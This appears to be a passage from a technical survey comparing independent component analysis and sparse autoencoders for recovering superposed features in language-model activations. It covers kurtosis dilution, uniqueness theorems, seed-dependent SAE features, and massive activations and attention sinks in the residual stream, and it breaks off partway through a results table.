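These examples all follow from the fourth-power rule for mixing independent sources, which *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures* (Bi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turns into a general law. If R sources have equal weights and equal kurtosis κ, their mixture has excess kurtosis κ/R. For unequal weights, scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the paper defines an effective width, 1/(q₁⁴ + … + qₘ⁴), and the excess kurtosis is at most the largest source kurtosis divided by that width. The paper presents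 the law for square mixtures, but the proof uses only independence, so the law also holds in superposition.

The law has worse consequences in superposition, however. In a square mixture, a typical direction has a large effective width, but each source also has an undiluted direction of width 1, and the law describes how hard those directions are to find. Superposition leaves no such directions. For m features with evenly spread random directions in d dimensions, the effective width is about m/3 along a random direction and at best about (m/d)² along a feature's whitened direction. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the best width is about 64.

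Bi and colleagues also conclude that detecting the non-Gaussianity of a balanced mixture from T samples requires R to be less than a constant times √T, so doubling R requires four times as much data. This is because the error in a kurtosis estimate shrinks as 1/√T, while the kurtosis itself shrinks as 1/R. In one simulation, they mixed 50 sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 1.5. The mixture's kurtosis of 0.03 equalled the sampling error at about 30,000 samples.

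This error applies to one direction chosen in advance. FastICA searches all directions, so chance patterns are more of a problem. In 512 dimensions, a whitened activation typically has length √512, or about 22.6. If w points straight at one of a million tokens, that token alone adds 512²/10⁶ ≈ 0.26 to the excess kurtosis, even if the data are purely Gaussian. With 4,096 features and p = 0.01, the excess kurtosis along a feature's direction is about 1.5, well above 0.26. With 16,384 features it is about 0.11, which is lower than the chance direction's.

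The number of tokens needed to reverse this grows with the square of the number of features. By the same rough comparison, 131,072 equally strong features would require about 180 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, so a lack of data need not rule out the search. However, FastICA can still return at most d components, no matter how much data is available.

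Real components have much higher excess kurtosis than the crowded examples would suggest. Liu and Han show one in GPT-2 Small that responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. Components for citations and video game language have values of 33 and 31. A mixture of independent sources can't have a higher excess kurtosis than its most kurtotic source. If features switch on and off, the "after" component must therefore contain one that is on for no more than about one token in 300, and that feature must dominate the score. This suggests that some features are much stronger than the rest, which is the favourable case for FastICA, but it is little evidence about the weaker features.

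Bi and colleagues looked for the dilution in brain scans from 155 people. They fitted ICA with 53 and with 100 components, and in each fit measured the gap between the five most non-Gaussian components and the median one. The gap was consistently smaller in the 100-component fit. They treat this only as supporting evidence, because changing the number of components also changes the subspace that ICA analyses.

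Their remedy, which they call purification, is to keep a few strongly non-Gaussian components, project the data onto the subspace they span, and run ICA again. In a simulated mixture of 50 sources, selecting 5 components raised the excess kurtosis from about 0.03 to 0.43. Purification is unlikely to help with superposition, because projecting 400 overlapping features from 100 dimensions onto 5 leaves nearly all of them present in a smaller space.

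### Features that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that features are independent, but features in language are not. Researchers have argued about a similar problem in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity across the brain. They use ICA to split the scans into spatial maps of activity, but there is no strong reason to expect the maps of different brain processes to be independent.

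Daubechies and colleagues (2009) used synthetic examples to argue in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that the popular algorithms FastICA and Infomax succeed on fMRI data because they handle sparse components well. Calhoun and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does indeed select for maximal independence* that these examples did not establish the claim and that both algorithms were working as designed.

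For FastICA, part of the disagreement comes from what the algorithm computes. It measures the non-Gaussianity of one score at a time and forces the scores to be uncorrelated, but it never measures independence directly. This makes no difference if independent non-Gaussian sources exist and there are no more of them than dimensions, because maximising non-Gaussianity then finds them. Otherwise, FastICA still returns uncorrelated scores, but they may not be independent.

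With the kurtosis contrast, FastICA can fail to separate even independent features, because the update has almost nothing to amplify when features are on for about 21% of tokens. FastICA can also separate some dependent features. For example, two features that never occur together are dependent, but if each is on for 1% of tokens, their correlation is only about −0.01, and FastICA separates them almost as well as if they were independent.

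The previous section's two descriptions of the animal and dog activations show how this can affect interpretation. If 1% of tokens concern dogs and another 1% concern other animals, the strengths of "animal" and "dog" have a correlation of about 0.70, while those of "dog" and "animal other than a dog" have a correlation of −0.01. FastICA requires uncorrelated scores, so it will return something very close to the second description, even if the model itself uses the first. An SAE's sparsity penalty also favors the second description, because it needs one active feature on a dog token instead of two.

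But FastICA can fail to recover features even when they are sparse. Take two features in two dimensions that are each on for 1% of tokens and on together for 0.5%. The first feature alone, the second alone and the two together are then equally common, and each case produces activations along a different direction. After whitening, these activations lie on three lines 60 degrees apart, with equal lengths. As with the pentagon, the excess kurtosis is almost the same in every direction, so it gives FastICA no basis for selecting one. FastICA tends to return the separate features if they coincide less often, but if they coincide more often, it returns one component for the pair together and another for the difference between them.

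Daubechies and colleagues are partly right about what makes ICA work on sparse data, but the last example shows that dependence between features can make it fail even when every feature is rare and there is no superposition. In language, many features plausibly occur together much of the time, so dependence may matter as much as the shortage of dimensions. An SAE with a large dictionary can at least represent all three directions.

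### Tests with known features

Researchers could easily test these predictions by building artificial activations from known superposed features, running FastICA on them and comparing the components with the true directions. No one seems to have published such a test, but similar tests on SAEs have given mixed results.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran an early test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on synthetic data. The data had twice as many features as dimensions, and the features varied in frequency and were correlated. An SAE recovered the feature directions almost completely when its sparsity penalty was in the right range, even with a dictionary several times larger than the number of true features. The researchers chose SAEs partly because many of the best-known alternatives can find at most as many directions as there are dimensions.

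*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. Three of the four designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered nearly all of them, but only in one of two versions of the data. Shi and colleagues stress in their review of the theory that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a method has found the right directions.

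FastICA could match at most 100 of those 3,200 features, or about 3%. Even these would be hard to find. If the features are binary, the excess kurtosis is about 0.29 along a feature's whitened direction, compared with 0.15 along a random one.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides more realistic data, with over 16,000 features that are correlated, hierarchical and very unequal in frequency. The true directions are known, so the data could also be used to test ICA with dependent features.

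The nearest thing to a comparison comes from biology. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) simulated the activity of 20,000 genes from 100 hidden variables, trained a network to compress it into 150 dimensions, and applied ICA and SAEs to the compressed data. For the original hidden variables, the highest correlation with any ICA component was 0.50, compared with an average of 0.19 for the SAEs. The SAEs did better on modified versions of those variables, which directly determined the gene activity, with 0.74 compared with 0.54 for ICA. Schuster concluded that SAEs had no significant advantage over the simpler methods at identifying the variables.

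This is weak evidence about superposition. The simulation had fewer original hidden variables than dimensions, although it also contained other quantities the network could represent. The variables were also poor sources for ICA. Each followed a Poisson distribution, whose excess kurtosis is one divided by its mean, and the means ranged from 1.1 to 110. Most of the variables were therefore close to Gaussian, unlike the rare features that interpretability researchers hope to find in language models.

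## Methods that estimate more features than dimensions

FastICA cannot return more than d components because it makes them perpendicular after whitening. A method that finds more features needs another way to distinguish the columns of the mixing matrix A. Overcomplete ICA uses higher moments of the activations and still assumes independent sources. Sparse coding, the basis of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), instead assumes that only a few sources are active at once.

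### Decomposing the fourth-order cumulant

The fourth-order cumulant of d-dimensional activations is a tensor, in this case a table with four indices that each run from 1 to d. For x = As with independent sources, Wang and Seigal write it as

κ₁ a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + κₘ aₘ⊗aₘ⊗aₘ⊗aₘ

where κⱼ is the fourth cumulant of source j. Each entry of aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ⊗aⱼ is a product of four entries of the column aⱼ. The tensor is therefore a weighted sum of fourth powers of the mixing columns, and independence is what removes the cross terms between different columns. If only one set of directions produces this sum, decomposing the tensor returns A, whether or not its columns are perpendicular.

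One way to decompose the tensor is to rearrange it as a d²-by-d² matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix, reshaped into d-by-d matrices, span the same space as the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, which the literature calls atoms. Each eigenvector is usually a mixture of atoms, but rank distinguishes atoms from mixtures. An atom has rank one because all its columns are multiples of aⱼ, whereas a mixture usually has a higher rank. For example, the atoms of (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the identity matrix, which has rank two.

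De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, turned this into an algorithm called FOOBI.

1. Estimate the cumulant, rearrange it as a matrix and compute its eigenvectors. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of sources.
2. Rescale the eigenvectors. If every source has positive excess kurtosis, they now differ from the (suitably scaled) atoms only by an unknown m-by-m rotation.
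3. Find the rotation. FOOBI uses a function that is zero only for matrices of rank one or less, which reduces the search to a set of linear equations and a joint diagonalisation.
4. Fold each rotated vector into a matrix and take its leading eigenvector as a column of A.

Steps 2 and 3 resemble whitening followed by a search for a rotation, as in FastICA. But the atoms are symmetric matrices, which form a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, or 295,296 when d = 768, so they can be linearly independent even when the columns of A are not. When d = 2, this space has only three dimensions, so FOOBI could not find the five features of the pentagon.

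The memory required grows very quickly with d. At d = 768, the cumulant has 14.6 billion distinct entries, which take up 58 gigabytes at four bytes each. A million activations contain only 768 million numbers from which to estimate those entries. Podosinnikova and colleagues estimate that FOOBI's memory use includes a term that grows as d⁴m². For 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, that term is about 6 × 10¹⁸ numbers. The largest simulation by De Lathauwer and colleagues had 25 sources in 18 dimensions.

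Podosinnikova and colleagues avoid the large tensor by choosing a vector t, weighting each activation x by exp(t·x), and computing the covariance matrix of the weighted data. If the sources are independent, this matrix is also a weighted sum of atoms, with coefficients that depend on t. The matrices from enough random choices of t therefore span the same space as the atoms. This weighting is risky on language models because a token with an enormous activation can receive nearly all of the weight.

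To find an atom in this space, their method draws a random matrix G and solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. It looks for the trace-one matrix B in the space whose entrywise products with G have the largest sum. This objective is linear, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted set. The atoms (for unit-length columns) are corners, and if there are no other corners, the solution is an atom. New choices of G then give other atoms.

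With too many sources, the permitted set also has other corners. In simulations with up to 50 dimensions, the method reliably found an atom when m was below about d²/4, which would be 147,456 for d = 768. Podosinnikova and colleagues proved a weaker result, that for random directions the program finds an atom with high probability as d grows, provided m stays below 2d log d, or about 10,200 for d = 768.

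Its memory use grows only as d² times the number of weighted covariance matrices. For 4,096 features and twice as many matrices, it must store about 4.8 billion numbers, which is large but manageable. On real data, the method estimated 150 directions from 6.76 million image patches of 49 pixels in about two hours on a laptop. So memory and running time alone don't rule out overcomplete ICA for language models. Dependence between features may be the greater obstacle, since it brings back the cross terms that both algorithms assume are absent.

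### From ICA to the sparse autoencoder

Podosinnikova and colleagues point out that maximum-likelihood ICA is equivalent to standard sparse coding when the sources are assumed to follow a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so it favours codes with few large entries. The following losses, which training sums over all tokens, show how one method leads to the other.

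| Method | Code for an activation x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ICA | s = Wx | Σ g(sⱼ), subject to WWᵀ = I |
| Sparse coding | the s that minimises the loss | (λ/2)‖x − As‖² + θ‖s‖₁ |
| Reconstruction ICA | s = Wx | λ‖x − Wᵀs‖² + Σ g(sⱼ) |
| ReLU SAE | c = ReLU(Wx + b) | ‖x − Dc − b′‖² + α‖c‖₁ |
| TopK SAE | c = the k largest entries of Wx + b, with zeros elsewhere | ‖x − Dc − b′‖² |

Here g is a smooth penalty such as log cosh, ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of s, and D is the decoder, whose columns are the dictionary directions.

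*Learning Overcomplete Representations* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 2000) presents sparse coding with a learned dictionary as a generalisation of ICA. An earlier version, *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, gives the derivation. If the noise is Gaussian and the sources are Laplace-distributed, finding the most probable s for each x means minimising the sparse coding loss in the table. The method learns A by maximising an approximation to the probability of the data, which adds a term that stops the columns of A from growing without limit. Without this term, the columns could grow while s shrank, lowering the loss without changing the reconstruction.

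The inferred code is a nonlinear function of x. Without noise, it is the code with the smallest ‖s‖₁ that rebuilds x exactly. If the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 0.2) has the code (0.8, 0, 0.2), and (0.2, 1) has the code (0, 0.8, 0.2). Their sum, (1.2, 1.2), has the code (0, 0, 1.2), which differs from the sum of the two codes, so no matrix W could produce all three. In tests with three and four sources in two dimensions, Lewicki and Sejnowski recovered all the directions, usually in fewer than 20 iterations.

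This requires solving an optimisation problem for every activation. *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning* (Le, Karpenko and colleagues, 2011) avoids this by keeping ICA's linear code and changing the constraint. ICA requires WWᵀ = I because otherwise every row of W could shrink to zero or settle on the same feature. Reconstruction ICA replaces this constraint with a penalty on errors in rebuilding x from its code, so W can have more rows than x has dimensions. On whitened data with no more components than dimensions, the two methods become equivalent as the penalty weight λ goes to infinity.

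The new penalty is also quicker to optimise. On 20,000 image patches, learning six times as many directions as dimensions took an hour, compared with two days for an earlier overcomplete method. But the penalty is a weaker constraint. Le and colleagues had to stop some rows from shrinking to zero, since d rows alone can rebuild every activation. The penalty also allows duplicates, since a dictionary that contains each of d perpendicular directions twice, each scaled to length 1/√2, still rebuilds every activation perfectly. The code is a linear estimate of the sources, so the d/m limit applies to it as well.

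Le and colleagues show that an autoencoder with a linear encoder, no biases and the same weights in its encoder and decoder is identical to reconstruction ICA. A modern SAE differs in three ways. First, its encoder and decoder usually have separate weights, so it can read a feature along one direction and write it along another, for instance to avoid an overlapping feature. The early SAE of Cunningham and colleagues, however, shared its weights. Second, a modern SAE has a bias for each feature, which acts as a threshold against interference. Third, a nonlinear rule sets most entries of its code to zero.

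The ReLU lets an SAE recover both the French and dog features exactly from the one number they share, x = s₁ − s₂, whenever at most one is on, which no linear code can do. With encoder weights 1 and −1, the SAE's code is ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and these equal s₁ and s₂ in that case.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares five versions of the sparsity rule. The ReLU version penalises the size of the code, which also shrinks the entries that should be large. TopK needs no penalty because it keeps a fixed number of entries per token. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch, so complicated tokens can use more entries than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and passes values above it unchanged. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active entries.

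### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Since an SAE does not assume independence, the ICA theorems don't explain why it should find the true directions, but sparse coding has its own uniqueness theorems. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each activation combines at most k features and that no two codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same activation. The second assumption, called the spark condition, means that any 2k columns of A are linearly independent. With enough samples, any dictionary of m directions that reconstructs every activation exactly from at most k of those directions must match A up to the order and scale of its columns.

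The case k = 2 illustrates the proof. Each pair of features spans a plane, and activations that contain only those two features lie in it. The planes for "French and dog" and "French and citation" intersect in a single line, which is the direction of "French". For larger k, the proof intersects higher-dimensional subspaces in the same way, until only single directions remain.

The theorem does not require the features to be independent. They can occur together at almost any rate, as long as the data contain enough examples of the different combinations. But the theorem does require sparsity, because 2k columns cannot be linearly independent if 2k is greater than d. In 768 dimensions, at most 384 features can be active at once. Random directions satisfy the spark condition almost surely up to that limit. ICA's identifiability theorem for non-Gaussian sources has no such limit, but it requires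 the sources to be independent.

If only one of the pentagon's five features is active at a time, the activations lie along five lines and the sparse dictionary is unique, but the kurtosis contrast does not pick out any of the five. Features that point in opposite directions violate the spark condition, but a non-negative code can still separate them.

One version of the theorem requires k + 1 random examples of every combination of k features. For 4,096 features, this is about 25 million activations if k = 2, and about 10⁵⁵ if k = 20. Hillar and Sommer note that experiments suggest far fewer are enough in practice. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extended the guarantees to noisy data, to dictionaries larger than necessary, and to data with many fewer combinations.

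With noise, features can be hard to tell apart even if their directions are linearly independent, so the directions must also not be too similar. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, require that any change to a sparse code changes the activation by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. If two unit-length directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, swapping one feature for the other changes the activation only about 0.32 times as much as it changes the code, so a small amount of noise can hide the swap.

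Peng and colleagues also compare dictionaries of different sizes. They prove that if the combinations of features are varied enough, no dictionary can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer active entries than the true one, and any smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many as the true one on some inputs. For example, if a dictionary replaced "tree" and "sidewalk" with a single direction for the two together, it would need a second direction to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own.

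Nested features such as "animal" and "dog" remain ambiguous here too. Subtracting any multiple of the "animal" direction from the "dog" direction does not change the activations if the "animal" strength increases to compensate, and the number of active features stays the same. But Peng and colleagues observe that both features are still on for exactly the same tokens, so a researcher who reads those tokens would reach the same interpretation.

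### Why training can miss the unique dictionary

These theorems apply to a dictionary that already reconstructs the activations with a sufficiently sparse code, but they don't guarantee that training will find one. The SAE loss is non-convex in the weights, so gradient descent can end in different local minima depending on where it starts. Hillar and Sommer left open when dictionary learning converges to the right answer.

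Even with the right dictionary, a single pass through the encoder infers the code imperfectly. In the earlier example of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, each on for 1% of tokens, the noise along a feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.26, compared with a signal of 1. A threshold of 0.5 detects the feature on 97% of the tokens where it is on, but noise alone exceeds the threshold on almost 3% of the other tokens, so about three quarters of detections are false. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces the false share to about one fifth but misses 17% of the tokens where the feature is on. Separate encoder weights don't help here, because the feature's own direction is already the best one to project onto.

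Sparse coding can do better because it considers all the features together. In this example, about 41 features are on at a time. Hillar and Sommer cite a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, that recovery with a known dictionary needs a constant times k log(m/k) dimensions. Here that is about 189 times the constant, so 512 dimensions could well be enough. An SAE trained on such data may therefore change its dictionary to suit its weak encoder, and the directions with the lowest loss may not be the true ones.

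*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports an even harder test, in which most SAE designs recovered almost none of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. With 20 features active on average, k log(m/k) is about 101, slightly more than the number of dimensions. Random directions satisfy the spark condition for k = 20, so the dictionary is unique in principle, but inferring the code would be difficult even if the dictionary were known. The SAEs also left around 30% of the variance unexplained, whereas the uniqueness theorem concerns exact reconstruction. These failures are compatible with the theorem, and SAEs may do much better on data with fewer features per dimension.

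### Recovery on toy data and in embedding models

In 2022, researchers at Conjecture tested an autoencoder on such data. They measured recovery by finding the closest dictionary direction to each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities. Recovery was nearly complete over almost a tenfold range of sparsity penalties. When the penalty was too low, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well while recovering the features poorly.

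The true features of a real model are unknown, so the Conjecture team looked for signs of success that don't require knowing them. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the reasoning that two dictionaries are unlikely to agree unless both have found the true features. The results on a small language model differed enough from the toy results that the team called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

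Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary with too few entries can still recover the most common features, if its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible and the number of active entries is right. The guarantee covers each feature that is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features left out of the dictionary combined. If frequencies fall as the inverse square of rank, for example, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of the dictionary size. Their simulations recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

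They tested the prediction on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE, where a match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal components. This is fairly strong evidence that SAEs respond to some stable structure in the embeddings, but embeddings of whole texts may differ from the residual stream. The theorem also assumes a low loss, so it does not cover bad local minima.

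Some of the feature splitting commonly observed as dictionaries grow may come from setting the number of active entries too low. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, a feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the SAE got larger, because narrower features took over some of its tokens, and then easier again in the largest SAEs. This dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active entries as the largest.

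### Features that change with the random seed

If two SAEs reconstructed the activations exactly with the right sparsity, and the conditions for uniqueness held, they would have the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how close real SAEs come to this. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, but with different random initial weights, then matched features between the two to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other SAE.

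About 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,072 entries trained with different random seeds on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B. For a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. When this smaller SAE was trained with nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear interpretation is poor evidence that a feature is one of the model's own, and any single SAE probably misses many interpretable features.

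Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss. The details suggest that frequency matters as well. The features that fired most often tended to recur across all the seeds, whereas the rarest tended not to, and larger dictionaries had less overlap. This fits with the results of Peng and colleagues, who looked for the features of a small dictionary in larger ones and so tested mainly common features. The sparsity rule also makes a difference, since SAEs with a ReLU and a size penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. (Massive activations are another possible cause of disagreement, which a later section covers.)

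Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features are noise or different descriptions of the same thing. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 dictionary entries, on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of runs, while 10% appeared in no more than 5%. These figures are not comparable with the 30% for Llama because the model, location, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

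The unstable features were on for 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. More training made more features stable, but only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An SAE with a ReLU and a size penalty had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK version, so greater agreement between seeds can come with lower accuracy.

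The unstable directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned changed much less. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for its own. This suggests that different SAEs divide the same subspace in different ways. However, the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the residual stream's 768, so two SAEs could share it and still have almost entirely different directions within it.

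Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen in a synthetic experiment with 80 features along generic directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane, with 8 active at a time. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a direction learned for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition fails for those 20 because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Better optimisation would not necessarily make the seeds agree here. If the features were independent, their directions would still be identifiable under the ICA theorems, but only from moments higher than the fourth, which are hard to estimate.

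As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but an automated method still found convincing explanations for many of the features that remained. Recurrence across seeds is therefore a useful check that interpretability scores do not provide. They also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but some of their features had drifted towards less stable directions. This suggests that those directions are somewhat useful for reconstruction.

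## Massive activations in the residual stream

Most of the examples so far mixed features of similar strength, but in most large language models the residual stream also contains a few values thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. Here "activation" means one number in the vector, not the whole vector. When Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, each layer outputs about 40,000 numbers, and at most four of them are massive.

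### Outlier dimensions

Massive activations occur on only a few tokens. Transformers can also have outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the residual stream that are large on many or all tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in Llama 2, counting a dimension if its magnitude exceeded 6 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them contained massive activations.

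The separation is less clean in GPT-2 Medium. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found dimensions that were large at every position, with the most extreme values on the first token. They attribute these outliers to Adam, the usual optimiser, which keeps running averages of the gradient for each parameter separately and so gives the coordinate axes a special role. Small GPT-2 models trained with Adam had a kurtosis of 140, compared with about 3 for models trained with plain gradient descent. A version of Adam that first rotates the gradients removed the outliers without making the model worse.

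Kurtosis across the dimensions of a single activation, which equals 3 for a Gaussian, is different from the kurtosis ICA uses, which is measured along one direction across tokens. A dimension that equals 50 on every token would greatly raise the first but have no effect on the second, because centring removes a constant. Massive activations are a greater concern for ICA than a constant dimension because they are large on some tokens and absent on others.

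### Magnitudes and locations

Published magnitudes depend heavily on which tokens a study includes. The first position matters most, and it can hold either an ordinary word or a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which some tokenizers add before the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues left out the BOS token in most of their measurements, while *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested many models with and without it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) recorded activations only at the words whose grammar it studied. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) study how the spikes form and also report magnitudes.

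| Model | Largest value | Median | Tokens included | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | All, no BOS | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | All, no BOS | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | All, no BOS | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-style 1B | 1,416 | 0.8 | All, with BOS | Owen and colleagues |
| Llama-style 7B | 3,818 | not given | All | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
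| Llama 3.2 1B | about 400 | not given | Five random tokens, no BOS | Mao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | about 8,000 | not given | Chosen words only | Li and Subramani |
| Llama 3 8B | 30–40 | not given | Chosen words only | Li and Subramani |

Llama 3 8B does have massive activations, despite the last row. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of its 128,256 vocabulary items in the first position, 99.8% produced a spike. The likely explanation is that Llama 3's tokenizer, unlike Qwen2.5's, normally adds a BOS token, so an ordinary word is never first.

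Within a model, the spikes always fall on the same few dimensions. In Llama 2 7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, and the spikes occur on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. In Llama 2 13B they are dimensions 2100 and 4743, and the spikes occur only on the first token. In Mixtral, spikes also occur on other delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of". In Falcon 7B and two sizes of Gemma 3, however, Owen and colleagues found massive activations on words with more meaning, such as "polished" and "cold".

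Some models have massive activations only when the input includes the BOS token. Owen and colleagues found this in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma 3 models had massive activations with or without the token, though the activations were much smaller without it. OLMo 2 7B had none even with the token.

### How a spike forms

Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the spikes in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early feed-forward blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block in layer 2 produces the spike. Later blocks typically add a hundred to a thousand times less to the affected dimensions, so the spike stays almost unchanged until the feed-forward block in layer 31 adds values of the opposite sign. Activations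 from the first or last layers may therefore contain no spikes.

The feed-forward blocks in these models compute

y = W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where h is the normalised activation, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Because the block multiplies two projections of the same input, its output can grow with the square of that input.

In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged on spike tokens. The output in each spiking dimension k is then approximately

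λₖ(u·h)²

where u is a direction that nearly all the spiking dimensions share, and λₖ is a large constant. A token whose activation lines up with u spikes in all those dimensions at once, in the ratios set by the λₖ. The four largest values in Llama 2 7B fit this pattern. They are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, presumably one pair for each of two tokens, and the ratio within each pair is about 1.7.

Mao and colleagues checked the assumption about SiLU in six models and found that it held approximately only in Llama 2 7B. They propose instead that a single input dimension acts as a gate. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is dimension 894 of the normalised activation. In one example, its value was 8.8 on the first token, while every other entry for that token was below 2 in magnitude. They prove that as this value x grows, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In Llama 3.2 1B, that vector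 is almost exactly a multiple of one column of W_down, and nearly all of that column's norm comes from a few dimensions.

They tested the gate by feeding the block random vectors. The output had massive activations when a vector's largest entry was in dimension 894, but not when it was in either of two other dimensions. They found a gate in all six models, although its position and sign varied. The two accounts differ on the details of the block, but in both, a moderately unusual input produces an enormous output along a fixed direction.

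The first token triggers this reliably because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are therefore the same in every text, so the attention block applies a fixed linear map to it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map moves almost any token towards u. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the same process in Qwen3 4B, where the first token looks ordinary until one layer's normalisation and feed-forward weights amplify it.

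### Attention sinks

In an attention head, each token distributes weights that sum to 1 over itself and the tokens before it. When none of these tokens is relevant to the head, it still has to assign the weight, and it often assigns it to the first token. A token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium.

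Normalisation makes spike tokens convenient sinks. In Llama 2 7B, the spike on the first token averages about 2,557 in one dimension and −1,507 in the other. Before the learned scale is applied, normalisation rescales the 4,096 entries to a root mean square of 1, which turns these values into about 55 and −33 and a typical entry of 0.2 into 0.004. The next block therefore receives almost the same vector whatever the token was, and an attention head can learn to detect that vector and send unneeded weight to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to every later token, like a bias term in a linear layer.

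Mao and colleagues tested this link in Llama 3.2 1B by overwriting the first token's gate value. The token normally received 89% of the attention in the next layer. Setting the gate to −7.5 or lower removed the spike and cut the token's share to about 46%, some of which is unavoidable because the first token can attend only to itself. But setting the gate to zero left the share near 89%, even though ordinary tokens do not spike at that value. Something else about the first token must therefore help produce the sink, and perhaps the spike too.

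Spikes and sinks can also occur separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if one position received more than 30% of its attention on average. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
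|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
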